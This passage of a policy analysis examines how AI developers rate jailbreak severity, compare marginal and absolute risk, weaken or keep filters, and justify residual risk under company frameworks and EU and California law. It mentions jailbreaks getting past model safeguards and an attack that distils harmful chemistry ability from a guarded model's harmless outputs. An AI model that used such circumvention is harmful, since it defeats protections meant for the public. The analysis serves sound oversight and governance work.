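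Adding the scores makes sense if each one works like a logarithm. If one extra point on any axis means three times as much risk, then two extra points, on the same axis or different ones, mean nine times as much, so adding points multiplies the underlying risks. Multiplying them is reasonable because total harm depends on the damage per attack, the number of possible targets and the number of people able to attack. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the product should be zero, but the other three scores could still add up to a large total, so Anthropic needs a separate rule for zero gain.

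Anthropic allows a scorer to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. One reason to raise it is that a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. A scorer can also raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness or if attackers could combine it with another open weakness.

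### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of internet services used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers. Anthropic imagines three jailbreaks that each lead a model to identify this flaw.

The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases. Two of them take place in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell at that time. Capability gain is high, so the jailbreaks receive serious ratings. The third takes place today, when everyone knows about the flaw and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

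Log4Shell is still just as dangerous on an unpatched server. It has the maximum rating of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. A CJS level instead measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have.

A CJS level can therefore go out of date. It may fall when other models catch up, and rise when someone posts a secret technique online. The floor rule stops a scorer from overriding a calculation, but a new calculation can still give a lower level later. A level without a date is of little use, especially when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

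By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score CJS-0. If weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the capability gain is zero and the other three axes don't count, even if there were proof that a hostile group had used the technique. But if the scorer considered what the technique might yield on harder code, the gain might be above zero, and the other axes would then count. The draft scale gives the two sides a clearer way to state their June disagreement, but it would not have settled it.

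### How much depends on the scorer

Adding up the scores on each axis can produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and counts equally. A jailbreak that gives experts a devastating new capability, but works on a single flaw, takes great skill and is still secret, might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. A jailbreak that adds only a little to existing tools, but is very broad, effortless and public, would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13.

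The second result is reasonable if thousands of criminals will use the public technique, but the first is too low if the single flaw is as serious as Log4Shell. Anthropic's list of reasons to raise a level covers such a flaw, so the scale can still give the right answer, but only if someone decides to override the calculated level.

Scorers also have to use judgement at every other step. Experience with CVSS, which has more detailed rules, suggests that they will often disagree. In a study by Julia Wunder and colleagues, 59 CVSS users rated flaws they had already rated in an earlier survey, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings the second time. Anthropic's axes are harder to apply than many of those in CVSS, because the scorer has to estimate what an expert could do with a model's output.

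Capability gain is also the score a developer can influence most, because it chooses which weaker models to compare and which tasks to give them. If it finds no gain, the assessment ends. The floor rule doesn't prevent this, since it applies only after the scorer has set the initial scores. A developer also has reasons to want a low level, which can spare it bad publicity, an emergency repair or, after June, a suspension.

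Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone how soon to update a safeguard and don't guarantee that they will act. According to the article, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. If other developers published no jailbreak ratings, that would therefore be poor evidence that their models have few jailbreaks.

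A technique that a trusted finder keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so a developer can keep the severity level low by persuading the finder to stay quiet. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger, but an attacker might still find the same technique independently.

A government could not decide how to respond to a jailbreak from its severity level alone, even if that level were reliable. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation answers a series of questions to decide what to do, such as whether to repair a flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. Security teams found both useful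 because a CVSS severity score doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack or specify a response.

Anthropic has done little to link severity levels to responses. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Officials deciding whether to suspend a model would need guidance on much less extreme cases.

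### Does the scale work outside cybersecurity?

Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks. The scale's approach to capability gain suits that subject because a scorer can give the same code to several models and run any exploits they produce. Biology has no comparably quick test, because properly checking a model's answers about biological weapons could require dangerous laboratory work.

The breadth of a jailbreak may deserve less weight in biology too. If thezvi is right that a single conversation could matter, a jailbreak might be serious even if it worked on only a narrow range of requests.

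The zero rule would work badly for sexualised images. Suppose someone found a jailbreak that undid X's restrictions on Grok. Because older tools could already undress people in photos, a scorer might well put capability gain at zero and stop, even though Grok's ease of use and reach caused much of the harm. According to Mitchell, Anthropic does count a material saving in expertise, time or resources as a gain, so a generous scorer could continue scoring. A scale for image abuse would work better if it dropped the zero rule and counted victims.

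### Rival schemes and revisions

A few days before Anthropic published its scale, CNAS proposed one for the government to use, with four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them resemble Anthropic's. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, unlocks measures how dangerous the released content is and whether it was already available, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

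Depth, the useful addition, records whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. AISI's work on Fable 5 progressed from single exchanges to several malicious actions in a row in about two days. Anthropic's scale captures such progress only indirectly, because it rates a jailbreak as easier to weaponise when the model does more of the work.

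CNAS also proposes moving the grading of jailbreaks from developers to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. The response could range from a repair to identity checks or a complete shutdown. In June, this process would have produced a comparison with weaker models that was independent of Anthropic.

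The government was not neutral either. Earlier in the year, it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports stricter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives for the export controls. Sacks denied any connection. Officials could make their severity ratings more credible by publishing the test results behind them.

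0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula that gives much more weight to how many models a jailbreak affects. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score from 0 to 10 is

*score* = 10 × (0.25*v* + 0.15*m* + 0.3*r* + 0.3*d*),

where *v* is the share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable, *m* is the share of tested models, *r* reflects the range of subjects and *d* the danger of the output. Each runs from 0 to 1. Consider a jailbreak that works on one of ten models and one of five developers but gets full marks for range and danger. It scores 6.65. Another that works on all ten models, with the same range but output half as dangerous, scores 8.5.

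That ranking helps someone decide which technique the whole industry should fix first. It is less helpful for a case like Fable 5, where the government feared a single model because it was more capable than the rest. A jailbreak that worked only on the world's most capable model would lose points for affecting just one model.

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates what it costs to find a jailbreak instead of grading individual jailbreaks. The estimates cover chemical, biological and cyber requests and don't rely on the developer's judgement, but they leave out how much the attacker gains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* launched the leaderboard alongside a minimum standard for safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that some developers already use.

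On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed a common rating system in the style of CVSS. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared scale would make developers' ratings easier to compare, though companies would still set the standard for their own products.

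Government guidance may help with measuring capability gain, the hardest axis to judge. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, has published draft practices for evaluating uplift and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. If NIST specifies which existing tools to compare a model with and how to run the comparison, developers will find it harder to get a result of zero capability gain by choosing easy tasks.

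## Does it matter that other models already offer the same help?

Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak at zero if attackers could do the same things without it. Developers also reason this way when they decide which requests to block. They consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. If some kind of help adds almost no marginal risk, blocking it may hinder honest users without stopping attackers.

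### The case for allowing what others allow

Suppose a model refuses to look for a common kind of flaw in a company's code. An intruder can get the same list of flaws within minutes from an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The company's own programmer may not have that option, because the employer has approved only one supplier. In that case, the filter delays the programmer's fix without stopping the intruder.

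The argument depends on attackers being able to switch models more easily than defenders. If both could switch equally easily, the filter would hinder defenders as little as it hinders attackers, and the developer would have no strong reason to remove it. Hugging Face lost time switching models during its July break-in, which is some evidence that defenders find switching harder, at least in an emergency.

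Anthropic used the argument in July to explain the rules for Fable 5's cyber filter. It reasoned that letting Fable find and fix a flaw is beneficial if many widely available models can find it. It added that security specialists have long believed that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, and that the US government agrees "in the vast majority of cases".

This is a good reason to help people who report the flaws they find, but a weaker reason to open a model to the public, because an attacker who finds a flaw won't report it. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from published reports, so it blocked Fable from generating exploits automatically.

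Some users switch models when one refuses, and the platform that gave virologists access to Claude made the switch for them. But switching defeats a filter only if the other model is about as good, and the older Claude models that the bird flu researcher switched to gave mostly clerical help.

### Counting only the added harm

A simple formula expresses the argument:

*added harm* = *N* × (*p* − *q*) × *D*,

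where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds with this model, *q* the chance with the best alternative, and *D* the damage from each success. If the model is worse than the alternative, attackers will use the alternative, so the added harm is zero.

In an invented example, criminals attempt 200 break-ins a year, and each success does $2 million of damage. They succeed 6% of the time with the model and 5% of the time with the best alternative. Twelve break-ins succeed with the model's help, causing $24 million of damage, but ten would have succeeded with the alternative. The model therefore adds two successful break-ins a year, or $4 million of damage.

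If a filter that kept these criminals from using the model would cost defenders $10 million in lost work, the developer should leave it off. But if the criminals' best alternative gave only a 1% chance of success, the model would add $20 million of damage and the filter would be worth its cost, even though the damage done with the model is $24 million in both cases.

Small differences in success rates are hard to measure. A tester would need about 8,000 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% success rate from a 5% one. The problem is much worse for rare disasters. Suppose ten groups a year tried to start a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. Raising each group's chance of success by just 0.01 percentage points would add $1 billion a year in expected harm, and no practical experiment could detect the change. A test that finds no difference between two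 models is therefore fairly reassuring about ordinary cybercrime but much less so about biological weapons.

### From open models to company policy

The idea became prominent in the 2024 debate over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that many warnings described what open models could do without comparing them with closed models or a web search. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond those alternatives, and found that existing research was too limited to establish its size. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency used the same test in a report that recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them.

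In that debate, people mainly used marginal risk to demand evidence from those who wanted restrictions. Developers now also use it to assess their own closed models, so the company making the comparison benefits from finding that the marginal risk is low.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic committed to assessing two levels of risk for each threat. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. thezvi approves of the August report for covering both.

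Marginal and absolute risk can differ greatly. If six developers offer models that are equally capable and equally easy to misuse, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because attackers would still have the other five models if it withdrew its own. Yet together the six models might raise the success rate in the example from 1% to 6%, causing $20 million of damage that counts toward absolute risk but not toward any developer's marginal risk. The summary table in Anthropic's February report gives only one overall rating per threat and doesn't specify which kind of risk the rating measures.

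Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated the precautions it plans to take regardless of others from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem: if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

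Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Its reasoning also suits its commercial interests, since a company that pauses alone loses customers as well as influence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes an initially "rather negative" reaction to the new policy, which dropped a commitment to pause. It also notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

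### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI has written a rule for what it may do when a competitor takes fewer precautions. It appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, and applies if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area such as cybersecurity without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, but only under three conditions:

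- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), begins its summary of the clause with "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this sentence. The full clause is stricter than the sentence suggests, and because OpenAI must announce any change, outsiders could challenge it.

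However, OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a competitor means little if the competitor publishes its weights. Anyone can remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, so almost any safeguard on a closed model would be stronger. If OpenAI decided that GLM-5.3 had High cyber capability, the main limit on weakening its own cyber safeguards would be having to judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. That is the marginal-risk argument again, and OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for a meaningful increase.

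The clause dates from April 2025 and was still part of OpenAI's policy in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company had begun rewriting the framework, partly because its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the rules OpenAI was applying. The rewrite could still change or remove the clause.

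Weak safeguards at other companies may release OpenAI from some of its requirements, whereas Anthropic's policy may require more of it when others' safeguards are strong. The policy includes commitments to follow the industry-wide recommendations when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Those commitments never take effect if nobody else adopts the recommendations. GovAI reports that Anthropic also promises to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost.

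### How small increases add up

Several releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and together cause a large increase in risk. If each release may raise the level of harm by 5%, the level after *n* releases can reach 1.05^*n* times the original, which is more than double after 15. Five developers that each released three models a year, and compared each model with the latest one available, could reach that point in a year.

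Suppose annual damage starts at $20 million. The first release adds $1 million and the fifteenth adds about $2 million. Neither increase would justify a filter that costs defenders $10 million, but after the fifteenth release annual damage has reached about $42 million.

A supporter of the marginal test can reply that if every release does more good than harm, so do all 15 together. That is correct if the developer counts the benefits as carefully as the harms. Defenders may also gain little from one more model if others already offer the same help. The reply fails if a developer treats any increase under 5% as zero, because 15 ignored increases can still add up to a doubling.

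Supporters can also argue that one developer's restraint sometimes changes nothing because competitors will raise the level of available help anyway. But developers also influence each other's decisions. Under a clause like OpenAI's, one company can cite another's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. The full effect of a release therefore includes the later releases and relaxations it leads to.

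If the baseline moves as other models improve, developers also have a reason to wait. The first developer to offer a dangerous capability adds a great deal of risk, and the next adds much less. Anthropic's jailbreak scale uses a moving baseline, as its Log4Shell example shows. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a developer could soon say that much of what it now blocks is available elsewhere.

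The delay still has some value. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before strong offensive abilities become widely available. A filter that keeps a capability from attackers for six months can prevent damage in that time, and defenders will have fixed some flaws by the time attackers catch up.

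### Easier access and combined models

The formula assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a more convenient tool can attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose easy access to the model raises the number of attempted break-ins in the example from 200 to 300. Damage is then 300 × 0.06 × $2 million, or $36 million, compared with $20 million if criminals had only the less convenient alternative. The added harm is $16 million instead of $4 million, which makes the filter worth its cost.

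Grok is the clearest real example of a model offering help that was already available elsewhere, since older tools could undress people in photos. The number of these images fell sharply once Grok's users had to pay, so many people had evidently used it because it was free and they already had access to it.

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as new if people could not previously have caused it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A model could therefore meet the test by automating familiar cyberattacks. The framework's definition of High cyber capability includes removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks.

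Comparing models one at a time can also miss what someone could do with several. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers could improve the open model's harmful chemistry abilities, closing about 40% of the gap with an unrestricted leading model. A model can therefore add risk even when its filters work as intended.

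Attackers can combine models, so *p* should be the attacker's chance of success with this model and everything else available, and *q* the chance with everything else alone. If the two models in the example gave a success rate of 8% when used together, the new one would add $12 million of damage, three times the figure from comparing them separately. But a filter can't prevent all of this harm, because blocking every harmless answer that might help an attacker would also block ordinary science.

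### Who chooses the comparison?

A study's result can depend on which alternative a model is compared with. AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols measured what AI adds by comparing novices who used leading models with novices who had only the internet. Comparing one leading model with another would also be valid, as a measure of what one more model adds, but it might have shown no difference.

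Another model should count as an alternative only if an attacker can get the help from it. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that could find the same flaws. GPT-5.5 has its own safeguards, so the relevant measure is how often an attacker would succeed with those safeguards on. If Anthropic treats GPT-5.5 as an available alternative and OpenAI does the same with Claude, each company could use the other's model to justify weakening its own filters.

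Open-weight models provide a more reliable comparison because no developer can withdraw them or restore their safeguards. GLM-5.3 exploited a known Chrome flaw almost as often as Mythos Preview, which suggests that an attacker who already had GLM-5.3 would gain little from Mythos on that task. The result is much weaker evidence about harder targets, where Mythos, the stronger model, may have a larger advantage.

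Outside review would make these judgements more credible. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and too coarse. That section is not about misuse, but the review shows that a developer can publish a low risk rating based on evidence that an outside expert finds weak.

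### Fixed baselines and industry-wide limits

A fixed baseline is the most direct answer to the problem of accumulation. If every release may exceed a fixed level by up to 5%, the fifteenth has the same limit as the first. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's framework compares the help a novice could get from a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's policy gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023.

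OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous, but it considers competitors' current models and their safeguards when deciding whether its own safeguards are sufficient. It can therefore weaken the protections it requires for a model that is still above the danger threshold.

Fixed baselines also have a drawback. Almost any current model, including those anyone can download, can do more than the tools of 2021. A developer that blocked everything beyond that level would deny defenders help that attackers already have, which is the original objection to filters. The better choice of baseline depends on the subject. A moving baseline is reasonable for finding common software flaws, where defenders gain a great deal and can repair much of the damage. A fixed one is safer for pandemic weapons, because one success could be catastrophic and tests can't detect small increases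 in risk.

An industry-wide limit would address the total directly, since no developer could exclude its own share by pointing to the others. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work sooner on a voluntary basis, and it wants countries to harmonise their rules. OpenAI also calls for leading developers to act collectively, and for governments to change developers' incentives and help with monitoring.

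Anthropic and OpenAI might benefit commercially from rules that burden smaller competitors or developers of open models, although Anthropic proposes sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The larger problem is that the rules wouldn't cover every model. Even if both companies agreed on strict cyber filters, attackers could still use GLM-5.3. A national limit can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a developer in a country that doesn't adopt one can keep increasing the help that anyone can get without safeguards.

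## Which weaknesses do company rules and laws let a developer leave in place?

No leading developer promises that its safeguards will stop every attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company expects to keep meeting its standard for biological safeguards, but gives no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". Every release therefore leaves some residual risk, meaning risk that remains after all safeguards. Company frameworks and laws mostly govern how a developer decides whether this risk is small enough.

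For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's standard recommends that developers show their safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". This allows jailbreaks that work only occasionally or that the developer fixes within days. It also allows safeguards that let some harmful requests through but catch the user quickly, because the standard accepts fast detection as an alternative to restricting the model.

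### What companies require of themselves

Five large American developers have published frameworks that call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous.

| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards against misuse | Standard for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, or a substitute for rare experts on novel ones | Protections at least as strong as those of 2025, covering more uses at the higher threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
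| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A "critical capability level", for example in weapons or cyberattacks | A safety case that the risk is acceptably low | An internal governance body |
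| Meta (February 2025) | The ability to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | No release at "high" risk until safeguards reduce it to "moderate" | Senior managers |
| xAI (August 2025) | Requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons | The model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries | Internal risk owners |

Only xAI sets a numerical standard that an outsider could check. The standard is lenient, because an attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a safeguard that fails 5% of the time. Whether a model passes also depends on which queries are tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably refused only plainly worded requests, so it would have passed a test of this kind that left out jailbreaks.

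Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the biology filters it introduced in 2025. This minimum is fixed, but attackers have improved since then, so a filter that only meets it protects less now than it would have in 2025. Anthropic also says it will maintain red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, which should reveal when the minimum is no longer enough.

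OpenAI's framework lets the company argue for its safeguards by showing that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A developer can therefore accept a weak filter if it has a strong case for its monitoring or vetting. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" is more permissive, because help that another model already offers might not count.

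At all five companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and any release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards. They must approve it only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

Anthropic's policy makes outside review optional for misuse risks. It requires a review only if a model can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. No level of biological danger triggers a review automatically. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its decisions were right.

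thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes a more basic criticism: the policy contains no test that a model has to pass before release. "You can just release things," he writes. Anthropic must explain its reasoning in risk reports every three to six months, which lets outsiders criticise a decision but usually only after the company has made it.

The policy gives Anthropic similar freedom to relax a filter. The company must either keep its safeguards as described in its last risk report or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next one. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish how many harmful requests a filter missed before and after a change, and the company left that figure out when it relaxed Fable 5's biology filter in August.

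### Weaknesses outside the frameworks

Some weaknesses remain because a framework doesn't cover them. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. The cyber filters that were heavily disputed in 2026 therefore depend on other company policies, which Anthropic can change without meeting any threshold in this one.

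Developers also deliberately protect weaker models less. In its February risk report, Anthropic explained that Claude Sonnet 4 had less extensive protections than its stronger models, including refusal training and channels for reporting flaws. The bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which supports the decision to guard such models less. But the decision is safe only as long as these models are too weak to help someone do serious harm.

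In May 2025, Anthropic also decided that its security standard for these models need not protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main biological threat was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Anthropic published both the exclusion and its reasoning, which makes this a clear example of an accepted weakness. The reasoning would no longer hold if one thief could do as much harm as many people using a jailbreak, as might happen with a model that could help design a new weapon.

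### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" relevant attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to such weapons.

The new definition concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it would let this team design, test and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

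Anthropic (2026) says in its list of policy changes that the revision should "better track the threat model of concern". There is a reasonable case for this, since even a good textbook might significantly help a trained team, so the old wording could cover models that made no real difference to whether the team succeeded. The new wording is also broader in one respect, because it includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the February risk report had described this threat as damage "far beyond" that of the pandemic.

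The change still affected the outcome. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it thought its models might give such groups significant uplift but still fell below the new threshold. Under the old wording, that assessment would have been very hard to distinguish from a finding that the models had crossed the threshold.

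thezvi accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A model could also make a team of existing experts much faster, or help them avoid a dead end, without replacing any of them. Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this danger. When it loosened Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, and said access to the raw capabilities of leading models could accelerate them. A state that already employs the specialists might gain a great deal from a model that doesn't meet the new definition.

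Anthropic changed the threshold two weeks before it released Fable 5. This doesn't prove that it changed the threshold to accommodate the model, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. But a company has to apply stronger protections only once it crosses its threshold. When Anthropic relaxed the filter in August, its policy for novel weapons did not yet require the protections it relaxed.

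thezvi expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to act cautiously when a model looks dangerous but technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. He still wants them to honour thresholds that have come to seem unnecessary, because a commitment is of little use if the company reconsiders it whenever it becomes expensive. He allows for changes based on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for a change made just before a release.

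The evidence that a model falls below the new threshold is also thin. In the September system card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 did. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the same underlying model, agreed that it was probably below the threshold. But the conclusion depended heavily on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

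The reviewers also questioned an automated test of the model's ability to analyse and design RNA sequences. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was limited to one million tokens, worth about $50. A larger budget might have improved the model's score. They were most concerned that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers.

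A judgement about replacing a leading specialist probably has to rely on specialists. This makes it more important to have enough of them and to let some work independently of the company.

### A safety case, step by step

The thresholds determine when a developer needs strong safeguards, and a safety case for misuse safeguards addresses whether they are good enough. In an example that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, a developer measures how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards and uses the result to estimate how much harm they would still allow.

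A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose 100 people a year want to use a model for an attack that requires 20 days of its help.

The next step is to estimate attacker effort. With a strict filter, finding a working jailbreak takes about 40 hours, and ten of the 100 people are willing and able to do it. Testers can estimate the hours by attacking the filter themselves, but the number of people who would persist is partly a guess.

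Monitoring detects each of the ten attackers after ten days on average, with the same chance of detection each day. The developer then needs two more days to fix the weakness, so an attacker gets the full 20 days of help only by going undetected for the first 18. The probability of this is *e*^(−18/10), or about 17%, so on average 1.7 attackers a year get all the help they need.

The last step is the remaining harm. If full help raises each attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, the safeguards leave about 0.033 extra attacks a year, or one every 30 years. In general,

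*extra attacks per year* = *A* × *e*^(−(*H* − *F*)/*D*) × *u*,

where *A* is the number of attackers who find a jailbreak, *H* the days of help they need, *F* the days the developer takes to fix the weakness, *D* the average number of days to detection, and *u* the increase in each attacker's chance of success. The formula applies as long as the fix takes no longer than the attack.

Relaxing the filter can weaken two of these steps. Attacks take less effort, so more people find a way through. Detection can also be slower, because fewer blocks mean fewer warnings. Suppose 30 people now find a jailbreak and monitoring takes 20 days on average to detect them.

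| Situation | Attackers with a jailbreak | Average days to detect | Days to fix | Attackers who get full help | One extra attack every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 30 years |
| Strict filter, slow fix | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 14 years |
| Relaxed filter | 30 | 20 | 2 | 12.2 | 4 years |
| Relaxed filter, better monitoring | 30 | 6.2 | 2 | 1.7 | 30 years |

The relaxed filter makes an attack more than seven times as likely, but the developer could cancel out the whole increase by detecting attackers within about six days on average. Fast detection is a legitimate reason to relax a filter if the developer has measured how fast its monitoring works, rather than just pointing out that monitoring exists. Anthropic's biology filters did nothing on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and the same fault also switched off the record of what they would have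 blocked.

A slow fix can undo the benefit of fast detection. If the repair takes as long as the attack, the developer has to stop the attacker another way, such as by closing the account or suspending the model. Closing an account is quick, but the user may return within days, as the operator behind the chikungunya application did. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, so all ten attackers in the example would get full help.

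The example also assumes that each attacker has to find a separate jailbreak, but one person may find one and post it online, where everyone else can use it with almost no effort. This helps explain why Anthropic commits in its February report to searching for widely available universal jailbreaks.

A developer can make almost any safety case succeed by assuming few enough attackers. An honest developer would therefore give a range for each figure and explain what evidence would change the decision, such as testers finding a jailbreak in four hours instead of 40.

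### What the law adds

The European Union does the most to make developers justify the risks they accept. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

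A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. It covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs must set risk acceptance criteria in advance, normally as measurable levels of capability, including at least one level that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it allows for error in its tests and safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the company must reduce it, and may need to restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it.

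The Code calls for safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model, but it sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Each company proposes its own criteria, so two signatories can accept different levels of risk, although the Commission can challenge the criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

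California relies more on disclosure. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

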